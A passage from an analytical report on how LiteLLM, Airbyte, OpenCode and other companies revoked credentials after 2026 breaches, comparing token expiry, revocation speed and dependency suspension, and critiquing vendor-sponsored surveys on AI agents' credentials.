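LiteLLM responded by removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation. This is closer to de-provisioning than to revoking tokens, because it removed the stolen tokens' permissions on the company's repositories before anyone had traced all the tokens. The company then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

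Users had a harder problem because the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in a program that never used LiteLLM. An operator who suspended only the permissions that relied on LiteLLM would have missed most of the exposed credentials. LiteLLM told users to change every password and key that an affected computer could reach. Martin reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the package, although automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. By the time of Martin's report, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

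### Credentials held for customers

Airbyte copies data between companies' databases and applications, so it stores credentials for both. Its chief executive writes in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) that an attacker exploited weak security in one of Airbyte's MCP servers and a tool that could reach the company's internal network. The attacker probably used Artex, an open-source framework that automates attacks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using the same framework to search GitHub for leaked OAuth application secrets.

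The attacker reached Airbyte's build system at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 16 November and first read customers' credentials at 6:20 p.m. Airbyte declared a security incident at 10:36 p.m., revoked keys and identities through the night, and shut down the whole cloud service at 4:45 a.m. Airbyte confirmed, or could not rule out, that the attacker had read the credentials of about 20% of its cloud customers.

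Airbyte could revoke its own keys overnight, but customers had to revoke the credentials they had given it. Airbyte began contacting customers about 16 hours after the attacker first read any of those credentials, and found evidence of further access two days later. Tricot warns that each exposed credential remains usable until somebody revokes it. A notice does not guarantee that anyone will, as the slow response to Heartbleed showed.

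The attacker returned on 25 November. Between 7:02 and 10:53 a.m., tampered versions of Airbyte's platform and nine of its connectors, which could send credentials to an outside server, appeared on Docker Hub, from which users install them. Airbyte began blocking downloads at 11:42 a.m. but did not pause its own cloud customers' jobs until 1:17 p.m., and some of those jobs had run the tampered images. It had replaced all the images by 1:40 p.m. Tricot lists the ability to publish on Docker Hub among the things the attacker had accessed, but does not explain why it still worked after the revocations nine days earlier.

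Context.ai, an AI company, had a similar gap. According to Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026), the company blocked an intruder from its cloud environment in March 2026 but did not yet realise that OAuth tokens were compromised. On 19 April, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed unauthorised access to its internal systems. Securonix attributes that attack partly to OAuth abuse.

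OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, could act even less directly than Airbyte. Its optional hosted service, Console, stores customers' keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An intruder reached one of its older systems on the night of 16 October 2026, and the next morning OpenCode emailed the 1.4% of Console users whose keys might have leaked. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that deleting a key from Console does not revoke it at the provider. Console's spending limits don't apply to a thief either, who can call the provider directly. Several users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700, but OpenCode had not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key.

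### What other controls might have changed

None of these companies can rerun its incident with different controls, so the following comparisons are inferences from the published times.

| Who was exposed | One-hour tokens | Faster revocation | Automatic suspension of the dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's customers | Little benefit while the attacker could renew them | Revocation by 11 August would have come before the attacker reached Cloudflare | Could have ended Drift's email access on 20 August instead of 28 August |
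| LiteLLM itself | The leaked copy of the master key would have expired months before its first known use | The same result, if somebody had revoked the key in May | No benefit in May, because the leak involved a key and not a changed tool |
| LiteLLM's users | Many copied tokens would have expired before the attacker's first known attempts | Useful only within hours of installation | Holding back new releases would have kept version 1.107.0 out |
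| Airbyte's customers | Copied tokens would have expired within an hour of the attacker losing access | Customers could have acted before the attacker had long to use the credentials | Would not cancel copied credentials, but could have blocked tampered images |

Expiry helps most in the LiteLLM case because the attacker waited, or took a long time to find the key. Other thieves are much quicker. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a Stony Brook University experiment in which somebody abused a decoy AWS key 7.86 seconds after the researchers published it. The export at Cloudflare took less than four minutes. A one-hour token leaves ample time for either, and Drift's attacker also had refresh tokens.

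For Drift, better detection would have mattered more than delivering the revocation faster. Salesforce could also have accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses, a restriction that Cloudflare recommends. Drift ran on AWS, and the export at Cloudflare came from a DigitalOcean address, so the restriction would have blocked that export. The attacker's earlier logins at Cloudflare came from an AWS address, and would have been blocked only if that address was not one of Drift's. The restriction might not have stopped an attacker who could still send requests from inside Drift's cloud environment.

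Automatic suspension looks best for LiteLLM's users. PyPI quarantined the release after an hour and 44 minutes, so a company that held every new version for one day would never have installed it from PyPI. A system that suspended the package on the Upwind researcher's report would have cut about three-quarters of that time. Holding releases works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. Security companies can inspect packages without deploying them, so holding can still work even if every ordinary user waits.

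Suspension protects less after an attacker has copied credentials. If a customer had disconnected Airbyte on 17 November but kept the same database password, the attacker could still have used that password directly. Pinning the connector images to approved hashes would have kept out the tampered versions on 25 November, unless somebody had approved the new hashes without examining the images.

Even this comparison is not possible for the Gainsight case, because the date of the first misuse has not been published. The case does show how suspending a dependency can disrupt customers when the platform cannot tell which of them are affected. Salesforce might have kept some products connected by suspending individual permissions, but only if it had enough evidence to separate them safely.

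These published incidents overrepresent thefts that went on long enough to cause trouble, because a company whose monitor stops a theft in the first minute may have little to announce. The affected companies also write many of the accounts themselves, while customers are deciding whether to keep trusting them.

First reports also tend to understate the damage. Google widened its warning about Drift after two days, Salesforce added to its list of affected Gainsight customers, and Airbyte found further access after its first notices. LiteLLM withdrew some of its early explanations as inaccurate or incomplete. A customer that receives such a notice would be prudent to replace every credential the breached company held, including any described as safe in it.

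### Surveys of organisations

Surveys include companies that have never published an incident, but most of the recent ones on agents' credentials have sponsors that sell identity or security products. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) with Aembit, which sells such products. The alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Among their organisations, 67% used agents that automate tasks and 52% used agents that retrieve data or do research.

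The survey found that responsibility for agents' access was often split between teams. This could slow revocation, because someone must have the authority to order it. The percentages are approximate. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and people who answer a survey about agent security may be more interested in the subject than their peers.

Other surveys asked more directly about keys:

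- A Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata Identity, an identity vendor, found that 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys for agents, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Gap Threatens Compliance, Fuels Identity Overhaul*.
- A report by the software company AGAT covers more than 900 executives and practitioners. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, gives its main results: 45.6% of technical teams relied on shared API keys when agents authenticated to each other, and 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.
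- *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports that 69% of enterprises had agents that shared credentials and 32% gave each agent its own limited identity.

The wording explains some of the differences. "Use or plan to use" combines companies that have static keys today with companies that may never adopt them. The 45.6% figure is about agents authenticating to other agents, while the 69% figure covers credential sharing more generally, so the two do not show that sharing increased. The surveys agree more closely on separate identities, which an operator needs to cut off one agent without cutting off others. Only about a fifth to a third of respondents reported having them.

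The label "persistent credentials" can also mislead. The *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey* from Akeyless, another vendor in this market, counts OAuth tokens as persistent credentials, along with API keys and static secrets. An OAuth access token may last an hour and an API key for years, so a company that uses only short-lived tokens could still be counted as using persistent credentials.

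The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that another Alliance survey, for the vendor Oasis Security, attributed much of the continuing risk to inadequate rotation of credentials. The sponsors have an interest in such findings, though the findings may still be accurate. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 76% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS had seen an increase in service accounts, API keys and other software identities.

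In the Strata survey, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could handle agents. Of these results, this is the closest to a claim that organisations can revoke access quickly, but it covers everything an identity system does, including sign-in and audit. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a measured revocation time, because a confident respondent may never have tried to cut off an agent, and a doubtful one may be able to do so within seconds.

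The survey that reported widespread credential sharing also found that 54% of enterprises had experienced an agent security incident or near-miss, rising to 63% at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Large companies may be less secure, but they may also run more agents or have more staff looking for problems. Combining near-misses with incidents makes the comparison harder still, because each respondent has to decide what counts as a near-miss.

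Respondents can also be mistaken about their own systems. LiteLLM's staff, for example, might well have said yes if asked in June 2026 whether they had dealt with the keys leaked in May. A more reliable survey would ask when the organisation last revoked an agent's credential, how many minutes it took for every service to refuse it, and whether anyone tested it afterwards.
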